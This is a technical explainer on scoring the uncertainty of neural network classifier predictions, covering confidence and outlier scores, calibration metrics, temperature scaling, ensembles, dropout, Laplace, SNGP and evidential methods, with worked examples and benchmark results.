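# Open-source tools for scoring the uncertainty of neural network predictions: confidence scores and outlier scores

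## What confidence scores and outlier scores measure

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Its builders train it on many examples labeled with the right class, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained classifier returns an answer for every input, but the answer alone does not show whether the classifier is almost always right on inputs of that kind or right only about half the time. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that attaches numbers to answers so that users can tell such cases apart.

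A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that should equal the probability that the network's answer is correct. An outlier score rises as an input looks less like the training data. Papers often call it an OOD score, for "out-of-distribution", and some software reports its reverse, an in-distribution score. Open-source libraries compute both scores. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can train a classifier, score its predictions and test the scores.

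### From input to probabilities

A classifier that labels photographs as cat or dog receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values. Its hidden layers transform the grid, and the last one outputs a shorter list of numbers called the input's features. These can be thought of as measurements of ear shape or snout length, though nobody chose them and most have no name. A final layer combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With logits of 2 for dog and 0 for cat, dog gets *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or about 0.88, and cat gets about 0.12. The classifier returns "dog", and its largest softmax probability, 0.88, is the simplest confidence score.

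This pipeline cannot output "neither", because the final layer has one output for each known class and softmax turns those outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, whatever the input. Softmax also loses information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9 for dog and 7 for cat give dog a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of −7 and −9. A photograph full of dog-like and cat-like detail can therefore get the same confidence as a photograph with almost none. The exponential in softmax adds to the problem by making the probability rise quickly as the gap between the logits grows. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability of dog from 0.88 to 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of the wrong predictions made with high confidence to this fast growth.

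### Two questions about one answer

Someone who relies on the classifier wants to know whether its answer is likely to be right. They may also want to know whether the input is like the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel set these out as two related problems, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. The confidence score is for the question about the answer, and the outlier score is for the question about the input. With ideal scores, all four combinations of high and low turn up:

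| | Low outlier score | High outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | A sharp photograph of a Labrador: "dog", 0.98 | An airplane: "dog", 0.97 |
| **Low confidence** | A small furry animal seen from behind in poor light: "cat", 0.55 | A bowl of soup: "cat", 0.52 |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. Training rewards the classifier only for features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane shares some of the features that distinguish dogs, the logits will favour dog by a wide margin, even though the picture looks nothing like a dog to a person. The confidence score will then be high although the image shows neither animal, which is the main reason to compute an outlier score as well.

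A prediction can be correct even when its outlier score is high. If the training data held only photographs, a cartoon of a dog belongs in the same cell as the airplane, but the answer "dog" is correct. An ordinary input can also get low confidence. ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use as a standard test, contains many pictures that show several of its listed objects. Li and colleagues found much higher uncertainty on them than on the rest, although those pictures come from the same collection as the training data.

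Real scores also put inputs in the wrong cell. Li and colleagues trained a standard image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and then fed it dogs. The network hadn't needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. An outlier score based on distance between features distinguished the dogs from the known classes barely better than chance. They conclude that no scoring rule can fix this, because the features lack the necessary information. That conclusion is hard to dispute for inputs that overlap so completely, but how often real inputs do so varies a great deal with the network and the outliers.

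### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The training distribution is the process that produced the training data. For the cat-dog classifier, that process might consist of certain phone cameras, the pet owners who uploaded pictures, and whoever decided which pictures to keep. An input from any other process is out-of-distribution.

Under covariate shift, inputs change in appearance or frequency, but the right answers remain among the known classes. Examples include night-time photographs of cats and X-rays from a new hospital's machine, if the diagnoses stay the same. Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes that were not in the training data, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Researchers divide semantic shift by distance from the known classes, so for a cat-dog classifier, a fox is a near outlier and an airplane is a far one.

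Users want different things from the scores depending on the type of shift. If the image shows a fox, the best outcome is a flag. But most users would rather have the right answer than a flag for a cat at night, and engineers design image networks so that changes in lighting or position don't affect the prediction. Li and colleagues point out that using the prediction to detect such changes works against that design.

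Unusual inputs also occur without distribution shift. Pictures of hairless cats may make up only one in ten thousand images and still come from the training distribution. Such a picture will probably get a high outlier score, which is correct by the definition above because it looks unlike most of the training data.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature instead sorts uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. The result of a fair coin flip stays uncertain no matter how much someone studies the coin. Most English speakers are equally unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but they can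 look it up in a dictionary.

A common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to use an ensemble, which is several networks trained independently on the same data, and compare their predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction counts as total uncertainty, the average of the networks' own entropies counts as aleatoric, and the difference counts as epistemic. Suppose two networks both give cat 0.5 and dog 0.5. The averaged prediction has a confidence score of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. If one network instead gives cat 1.0 and the other gives dog 1.0, the confidence score and total uncertainty stay the same, but each network's entropy is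 0, so the whole bit is epistemic.

As a first approximation, aleatoric uncertainty lowers the confidence score and epistemic uncertainty raises the outlier score. This explains why ensemble disagreement is a popular outlier score, but the pairing has several problems.

As the example above shows, confidence falls for either reason. The boundary between the two reasons also depends on the set-up. A blurred thumbnail may make it impossible to tell a cat from a dog until someone supplies the full-size original. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar case, in which two overlapping classes become separable once each input includes a second measurement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore describes the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

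A deeper mismatch is that the epistemic uncertainty calculated from an ensemble is still uncertainty about which known label is right. With unlimited cat and dog photographs it would shrink to nothing, even though the model could still be given a photograph of an airplane. In a small test of this, Li and colleagues trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how widely its weights could vary and still fit the data. As they added training examples, the range narrowed as expected, but outlier detection got worse.

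*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. The proof uses a small artificial problem in which one hidden coin flip sets the label of every input in region B. All training inputs come from region A, where labels are random and unrelated to the coin. The uncertainty about region B is epistemic because someone who knew the result of the flip would have none. More data from region A doesn't reduce this uncertainty, but a single labelled example from region B removes it completely. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

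Real training sets seldom miss a region entirely, but Young also proves a weaker version of the result in which region B's labels have some noise and a small share of the training data comes from there. If that share is one example in 100,000, which is ordinary for rare inputs, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 10,000 examples. The same paper also gives a reason to be careful with ensembles. Under some training regimes, the members converge on the same prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty does not change.

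### Judging a score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given a score of 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. It is also specific to one population of inputs. A classifier that is calibrated on photographs from the training distribution can still assign high confidence to wrong answers when the inputs come from a different distribution.

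Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Imagine a classifier that is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated and cannot help anyone pick out the mistakes. For that, a score has to rank cases well, and two measures of ranking appear throughout the literature. Here are ten invented inputs to the cat-dog classifier, six normal and four outliers, in order of outlier score:

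| Input | Kind | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a sofa | normal | 2 |
| Labrador in a park | normal | 3 |
| Black cat indoors | normal | 5 |
| Poodle | normal | 6 |
| Fox | outlier | 7 |
| Puppy in a basket | normal | 8 |
| Teddy bear | outlier | 12 |
| Hairless cat | normal | 14 |
| Airplane | outlier | 20 |
| Bowl of soup | outlier | 25 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random outlier above a random normal input. Six normal inputs and four outliers make 24 pairs. The fox ranks above four of the normal inputs, the teddy bear above five, and the airplane and the soup above all six, which makes 21 correct pairs. The AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A tie would count as half a correct pair. AUROC also works for confidence scores, with right and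 wrong answers in place of normal inputs and outliers.

FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. Accepting five of the six normal inputs here would be only 83%, so the threshold has to accept all six, and therefore every score up to 14. It then also accepts the fox and the teddy bear, two of the four outliers, so the FPR95 is 50%. FPR stands for "false positive rate". The "positives" are the inputs accepted as normal, which confuses many people who expect them to be the outliers.

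If the hairless cat had scored 9 instead of 14, the FPR95 would have fallen from 50% to 25%, but the AUROC would have risen only from 0.875 to 0.917. FPR95 depends on the worst-scoring few per cent of normal inputs, so an outlier score can have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR95. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that outlier scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 above 60%.

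Neither measure reflects how rare outliers are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 photographs are outliers, and the threshold accepts 95% of normal photographs and catches half the outliers. It will flag about 500 normal photographs and 5 outliers, so only about one in a hundred flagged photographs is an outlier. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one group greatly outnumbers the other, and they also reported a second measure that reflects the proportions.

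### Where the two scores come from

The two lines of work behind these scores took their present form within a year of each other. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate detectors for deep networks. They used the largest softmax probability to detect both wrong answers and outliers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, and normal test images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95.

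The same experiments show that confidence scores can rank inputs well even when they are poorly calibrated. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, which is far too high as a probability. Yet the AUROC for separating digits from noise was 0.90, because real digits usually scored higher still. The method did worse when the unfamiliar data was similar to the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an AUROC of 0.80 for separating newspaper text from tweets, but only 0.61 for separating it from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The tagger's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

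Many later papers tried to beat the baseline. One of the earliest, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), reported cutting the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Research on calibration grew rapidly after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Work from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. They attribute this to the quantity that training minimises, which keeps falling as the probability on the right class approaches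 1. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower that quantity further only by pushing the probabilities up. The inflated confidence carries over to new inputs, where the network still makes mistakes. In one run, error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while calibration worsened. The paper also popularised temperature scaling, which corrects the probabilities with a single adjustable number.

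The claim that "modern networks are overconfident" comes from a finding about the image and text classifiers of 2017, though people still repeat it as a general rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated, particularly those that do not use convolutions, the sliding filters on which earlier image networks relied. The paper concluded that a network's architecture strongly affects calibration, and that neither its size nor the amount of its pretraining fully explains the differences between models.

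## How to compute and calibrate a confidence score

Calibration varies so much between architectures that anyone who adds a confidence score to a model has to check it on that model's predictions. The scores that take the least compute come directly from the softmax probabilities, and for many models, correcting them with a single number makes them accurate enough. Methods that train several networks, or run one network several times, take more compute but can also measure how much the resulting predictions disagree.

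### Scores from one prediction

Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits returns logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The maximum softmax probability is 0.94. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, here 0.89. The third score is entropy, the measure of spread from the previous section:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

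where pₖ is the probability of class k. It comes to 0.40 bits here, and the most it could be with three classes is 1.58 bits. Margin and entropy are useful for ranking predictions, but neither is a probability of being right.

With two classes, maximum probability, margin and entropy all put inputs in the same order. With more classes, their orderings can differ. For example, the predictions (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum probability. The first is riskier by margin because its top two classes are tied, but safer by entropy because it gives one class zero probability. Most users want to know whether the top answer is right, so maximum probability is a sensible default.

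### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, before softmax. With a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which keeps them in the same order. The predicted class therefore never changes, so accuracy cannot fall, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits with this guarantee.

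To fit the temperature, a developer needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. The developer runs the network on these examples once and saves the logits. To evaluate a candidate temperature, the developer divides the logits by that temperature, applies softmax, and averages −ln(p) over the examples, where p is the probability of the correct class. This average is the negative log-likelihood, which most classifiers also minimise in training. An optimiser searches for the temperature that minimises it.

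For example, suppose a two-class network always has a gap of 4 between its logits, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but only 90% of its answers are right. The negative log-likelihood is smallest when the confidence is 0.9. A confidence of 0.9 requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, so the fitted temperature is 4 / 2.2, or about 1.8.

Real predictions have many different gaps, and one temperature cannot correct them all. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the fitted temperature, the average negative log-likelihood equals the average entropy of the rescaled predictions (in the same units), so the loss is as large as the probabilities imply it should be. If the loss is larger, the network is overconfident and the temperature has to rise.

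Temperature scaling helps even though it minimises the same quantity as training. The usual explanation is that training fits millions of weights to examples the network sees repeatedly, while temperature scaling fits one number to new examples and so can hardly overfit. Mattei and Loureiro caution that this explanation is incomplete, since some very large networks overfit without becoming less accurate.

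Temperature scaling fails when the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. Requiring a temperature of at least 1 prevents the method from raising confidence, but also from correcting an underconfident model.

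If software returns only probabilities, users can raise each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divide by the sum of the new values. This gives exactly the same result as dividing the logits by T. The machine learning library scikit-learn now includes temperature scaling as an option.

Platt scaling and matrix scaling are more flexible than temperature scaling. Platt scaling, for two-class problems, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. Matrix scaling, its many-class version, replaces each logit with a weighted combination of all the logits. For a thousand classes it has just over a million adjustable numbers, so it overfits small calibration sets, and it can change the chosen class. Guo and colleagues found that matrix scaling performed worse than temperature scaling. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later work made it competitive by penalising large adjustments.

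Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within a prediction, but it can change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, if one input has probabilities (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) and another has (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), a temperature of 2 reduces their top probabilities to 0.42 and 0.47, so the first input now has the lower confidence. Any threshold on the confidence score should therefore be set after scaling.

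### Measuring calibration

Developers usually report three numbers. For n predictions:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|, where nₘ is the number of answers in confidence bin m, accₘ is their accuracy and confₘ is their average confidence.
- Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)², where pᵢₖ is the probability of class k for input i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.
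- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability on the right class for input i.

Lower is better for all three. Here is an ECE calculation for 100 invented answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

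Weighting each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by the bin's share of the answers gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08. A reliability diagram plots the same accuracies against confidence, so the points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, as Guo and colleagues note, so a large gap may involve only a few inputs.

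Averaging within a bin can hide large errors. Suppose the top bin contains 25 answers at 0.90, all of them right, and 25 at 0.98, of which 18 are right. The average confidence is still 0.94 and the accuracy is still 0.86. But the answers at 0.90 are underconfident by 0.10, those at 0.98 are overconfident by 0.26, and the more confident answers are wrong more often. Splitting the bin in two raises the ECE from 0.08 to 0.13.

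Very narrow bins have the opposite effect and overstate the calibration error. If each bin held a single answer with a confidence of 0.8, its accuracy could only be 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of 0.32 between confidence and accuracy. ECE values are therefore only comparable when they come from the same bins and similar numbers of answers.

ECE measures only calibration, so a model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless, like the earlier one that attached 0.7 to every answer. If half the photographs are cats and half are dogs, a classifier that always gives both classes 0.5 has an ECE of zero. So does a classifier that always gives its answer 0.9 and is right nine times in ten. The second classifier has the better Brier score (0.18 against 0.50) and the better NLL (0.33 against 0.69). The same problem occurs in regression, where the network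 predicts a quantity instead of a class. The *Theory Guide* of Lightning UQ Box, an open-source library, warns that a model with very wide uncertainties can be well calibrated, and recommends reporting the average width as well.

The Brier score and the NLL are proper scores. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) defines these as losses that a forecaster minimises by predicting the true distribution. They combine calibration with sharpness, which is how far the predictions move from the average, so a constant prediction of 0.5 cannot score well. A better Brier score doesn't show which of the two improved, so it is worth reporting ECE as well.

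The Brier score and the NLL mainly differ in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score can't exceed 2 for one prediction, but the NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes or wrong labels can dominate the average NLL. In the earlier example, if the photograph that the classifier labels "cat" at 0.94 shows a dog, its NLL is 3.07 and its Brier score is 1.79. A temperature of 2 reduces them to 1.81 and 1.25. If the photograph does show a cat, the lower confidence raises the NLL from 0.07 to 0.31. Over many photographs with the same predicted probabilities, a temperature of 2 therefore lowers the average NLL if more than about 16% of them show dogs and the rest show cats.

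### Methods that compare several predictions

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one architecture but start training from different random weights. The developer runs each new input through all the networks and averages their probabilities for each class. The largest average is the confidence score. Training can end at many different points, so the networks learn somewhat different rules. They tend to agree on inputs like the training data and may disagree on other inputs. The suggested size in Lightning UQ Box is 5 to 20 networks, though ensembles in published tests are often smaller.

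Some libraries average the members' probabilities, but Lightning UQ Box averages their logits and then applies softmax, which can give quite a different score. Suppose one of two members gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.40. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, but averaging the logits gives 0.89, because the gap between the very confident member's two logits is much larger.

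Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's activations to zero at each step, so that the network relies less on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network perhaps ten times with different activations set to zero, and averages the predictions.

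The theory behind Monte Carlo dropout treats each pass as a draw from the set of networks that are plausible given the training data. Lightning UQ Box notes that other researchers have criticised this theory. One difficulty is that the developer picks the dropout rate, which strongly affects how much the passes differ. More training data would reduce real epistemic uncertainty, but it does not necessarily reduce the difference between passes.

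The Laplace approximation estimates how far the trained weights could move before the network fitted the training data noticeably worse. Training stops near a minimum of the loss, so the loss rises in every direction from there. If it rises steeply as a weight changes, only a narrow range of values for that weight fits the data well, whereas if it is nearly flat, many values would do. The method measures this curvature and places a bell curve over the weights, centred on the trained values, with a variance equal to the inverse of the curvature. For example, if the loss, summed over the training data, has a curvature of 100 along one weight, that weight gets a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for a curvature of 1. The developer then draws sets of weights from the bell curve and averages their predictions, or uses a formula that approximates the average.

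The full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Practical versions therefore keep only part of the table, and the most common one treats only the last layer as uncertain. This takes much less computation, but all the plausible networks then share the same features, so the method cannot separate inputs whose features overlap.

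### Splitting the entropy

An ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a sampled Laplace approximation all produce several probability vectors for one input. The previous section described in words how total entropy splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. As a formula, the split is:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

Here pₘ is the prediction of member m, M is the number of members and p̄ is their average prediction. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, or aleatoric part, and I is the mutual information, or epistemic part. Mutual information is the average number of bits someone would learn about the label by finding out which member to believe.

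| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The confidence score is 0.5 whether two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) or both predict (0.5, 0.5). In the first case, more labelled examples of the same kind might resolve the disagreement. In the second, a sharper photograph is more likely to help.

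The split only works if the ensemble averages probabilities rather than logits. For the members that give cat 0.99 and 0.40, averaging probabilities yields a mutual information of 0.36 bits. Averaging logits makes the total entropy lower than the expected entropy, so the "epistemic" part is −0.03 bits. Anyone who combines a library's ensemble with their own entropy code should check which average the library returns.

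### Methods that need only one pass

A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes the network so that it can measure in a single pass how far an input is from the training data. SNGP limits feature collapse, the kind of overlap that Li and colleagues found between the features of dogs and cats. It does this with spectral normalization, which rescales the weights of each hidden layer so that the layer cannot stretch distances by more than a set factor.

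The limit works together with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 0.9 before this addition, two different inputs end up between 0.1 and 1.9 times as far apart as they started, so the layer cannot merge them. These bounds multiply from layer to layer, so the lower one becomes very weak in a deep network.

SNGP also replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that returns a variance with each logit. The variance is small near the training examples and grows with distance from them. In the usual version, the software divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, so each input in effect gets its own temperature. For example, a variance of about 7.6 would give the logits 4, 1 and 0 a temperature of 2 and a confidence of 0.74. The same logits would keep a confidence of 0.94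 if the input were close to the training data.

An evidential network replaces the softmax output with an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class k. Adding 1 to each eₖ gives αₖ, and the sum of the αₖ is S. For K classes, the probability of class k is αₖ / S and the uncertainty is K / S. With three classes and no evidence, every probability is 1/3 and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of (30, 30, 0), the probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, but the uncertainty is only 0.05. The network can therefore distinguish a lack of evidence from strong evidence split evenly between classes, which softmax probabilities cannot do.

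The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible probability vectors that narrows as S grows. The version that Lafage and colleagues include as a tutorial trains the network to minimise the expected squared error over this distribution, plus a penalty that discourages unwarranted evidence.

The main criticism of evidential networks is that S does not measure what the network has learned. Suppose identical inputs are labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. With equal evidence for both classes, the expected squared error is 0.5 + 0.5 / (S + 1). It falls from 0.67 with no evidence (S = 2) to 0.52 at S = 20 and 0.50 at S = 200. Training therefore keeps increasing S, whether the data contain ten such inputs or ten million. Only the penalty stops this growth, so the final S depends on the weight the developer gives the penalty.

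The problem isn't limited to this loss, because a label shows only which class occurred. A narrow and a wide Dirichlet distribution with the same mean predict the same class probabilities, so single labels cannot show which width is right. Evidential regression has had similar problems. Lightning UQ Box uses a revised loss for it because, according to its guide, the original has several drawbacks.

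An outlier score only has to rank inputs, so S may be useful even if its scale is arbitrary, but users would need to test this on each model. Posterior networks, which Gillis and Trappenberg list among the evidential methods, offer a more direct solution. They derive the evidence from the density of training examples around the input's features, so evidence rises with the amount of relevant data, as it should. They still depend on the features, though, so feature collapse remains a problem.

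The costs of the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Cost in training | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None beyond fitting one number | One pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | One pass per sample, often ten |
| Last-layer Laplace | A calculation over the training data after training | One pass plus a small calculation |
| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | One pass per member |
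| SNGP | One slightly slower training run | One pass plus the variance |
| Evidential network | One training run with a special loss | One pass |

### How the methods compare in tests

Lafage and colleagues used their library, Torch-Uncertainty, to compare several of these methods on ImageNet. They trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on about 13 million images in about 19,000 classes, then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ran both steps three times to get an ensemble.

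The test also covered two kinds of ensemble that need less compute. A Packed-Ensemble fits several smaller networks into one, and MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to make several predictions at once. Two columns below measure selective prediction, in which the model abstains on the inputs where its confidence is lowest. Coverage at 5% risk is the share of inputs the model can make predictions for while keeping its error rate on them at 5%. Risk at 80% coverage is its error rate on the 80% of inputs where its confidence is highest.

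| Method | Accuracy | Brier | NLL | ECE | Coverage at 5% risk | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67% | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.15% | 9.81% |
| Single, temperature-scaled | 80.67% | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.20% | 9.79% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 67.58% | 8.54% |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled | 82.19% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 67.92% | 8.49% |
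| Packed-Ensemble | 79.23% | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 62.01% | 10.88% |
| MIMO | 80.59% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 65.67% | 9.63% |

The paper labels its ECE values as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions, so that 0.01 means one percentage point.

Temperature scaling barely changed the single network's calibration, which was already good. This fits Minderer and colleagues' finding that recent image models without convolutions tend to be well calibrated. The ensemble was more accurate than the single network but less well calibrated until temperature scaling corrected it. The ensemble was probably underconfident, because averaging raised accuracy but cannot raise the top probability above the average of the members' top probabilities. If so, the right temperature is below 1, and the safeguard against such temperatures would have blocked the correction.

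The ensemble's advantage was larger in selective prediction than in plain accuracy. Its error rate was 8% lower than the single network's on all inputs, and 13% lower when both answered only 80% of them. At a fixed error rate of 5%, it could answer about 340 more of every 10,000 photographs. So besides making fewer mistakes, the ensemble seems to rank its answers better by confidence. The figures have no error bars, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

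Test-time augmentation averages predictions over altered copies of the same image, such as different crops. In this benchmark, it lowered accuracy to 75.12% and worsened calibration, raising the ECE to 0.24.

Ensembles helped less on other data. Lafage and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify sentiment in film reviews. The ensemble reached an accuracy of 93.0% against 92.55% for one network, a difference of only four sentences in a test set of 872. It improved the NLL from 0.27 to 0.24. Monte Carlo dropout left accuracy unchanged and worsened the NLL to 0.31.

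The ImageNet comparison includes no cost figures, but the paper's tests on time series do. On CricketY, a collection of motion recordings, the number of operations rose in step with the number of passes:

| Method | Operations (billions) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.71 | 87.28% | 4.15% |
| Packed-Ensemble | 3.73 | 87.00% | 9.30% |
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 14.83 | 85.24% | 3.82% |
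| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 37.09 | 87.56% | 5.50% |

Here the ensemble needed four times the computation of the single network and was two points less accurate and only slightly better calibrated. Monte Carlo dropout needed ten times the computation and was worse calibrated. On a task that involved labeling every pixel of a street scene, the deep ensemble was again the most accurate method but had three times the calibration error of a single network. Lafage and colleagues suspect that the altered images they used in training caused this.

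None of these classification tests includes the Laplace approximation, SNGP or evidential networks. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard, but they also rate outlier detection as top-tier for some methods that need less computation because they measure distance in a single pass. These ratings are qualitative and draw on many separate papers, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison on one model and dataset.

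### Choosing a method

If retraining is impossible, the first method to try is the maximum softmax probability with temperature scaling. It takes almost no computation, and the developer can check whether it helped by measuring the NLL and ECE on a separate test set. If epistemic uncertainty is also needed, a last-layer Laplace approximation can be added, provided the weights and training data are available. Monte Carlo dropout is an option if the network already contains dropout layers, but given the tests above, it is worth keeping only if it beats the temperature-scaled network on held-out data.

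If retraining and several passes per prediction are feasible, a deep ensemble has the best record. Three to five members are a reasonable start, with temperature scaling applied to their averaged prediction. The ensemble should again be compared with one temperature-scaled network, since the CricketY result shows that the extra computation does not always help.

If inference time is tight and only confidence is needed, few methods improve on a single temperature-scaled network. SNGP is worth the retraining when confidence must also fall on inputs far from the training data. An evidential network is as fast, but the doubts about its evidence make it a poor choice when the epistemic part must actually measure epistemic uncertainty. Packed-Ensembles add hardly any computation, but they were slightly less accurate than a single network in both comparisons above.

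## How to compute an outlier score

A network can assign extremely high confidence to inputs that look nothing like its training data, so a confidence score cannot also serve as an outlier score. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this for a large family of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Most outlier scores instead use the size of the logits or distances between features. They usually require no retraining, but how well each one works depends heavily on the network's architecture.

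### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

The hidden layers of a ReLU network replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

Suppose we multiply every value of an input by a growing number α, which moves the input outward in a straight line. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and come back, so the input eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the one with the highest rate keeps getting further ahead. For example, if the logit for dog is 2α + 1 in that last region and the logit for cat is α + 3, the confidence in "dog" is 0.95 at α = 5 and 0.9997 at α = 10.

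The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes' logits change identically in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, since ordinary training would hardly ever violate it. Temperature scaling does not prevent the rise in confidence, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only delays it. Designs such as SNGP help because their output depends on distance from the training data.

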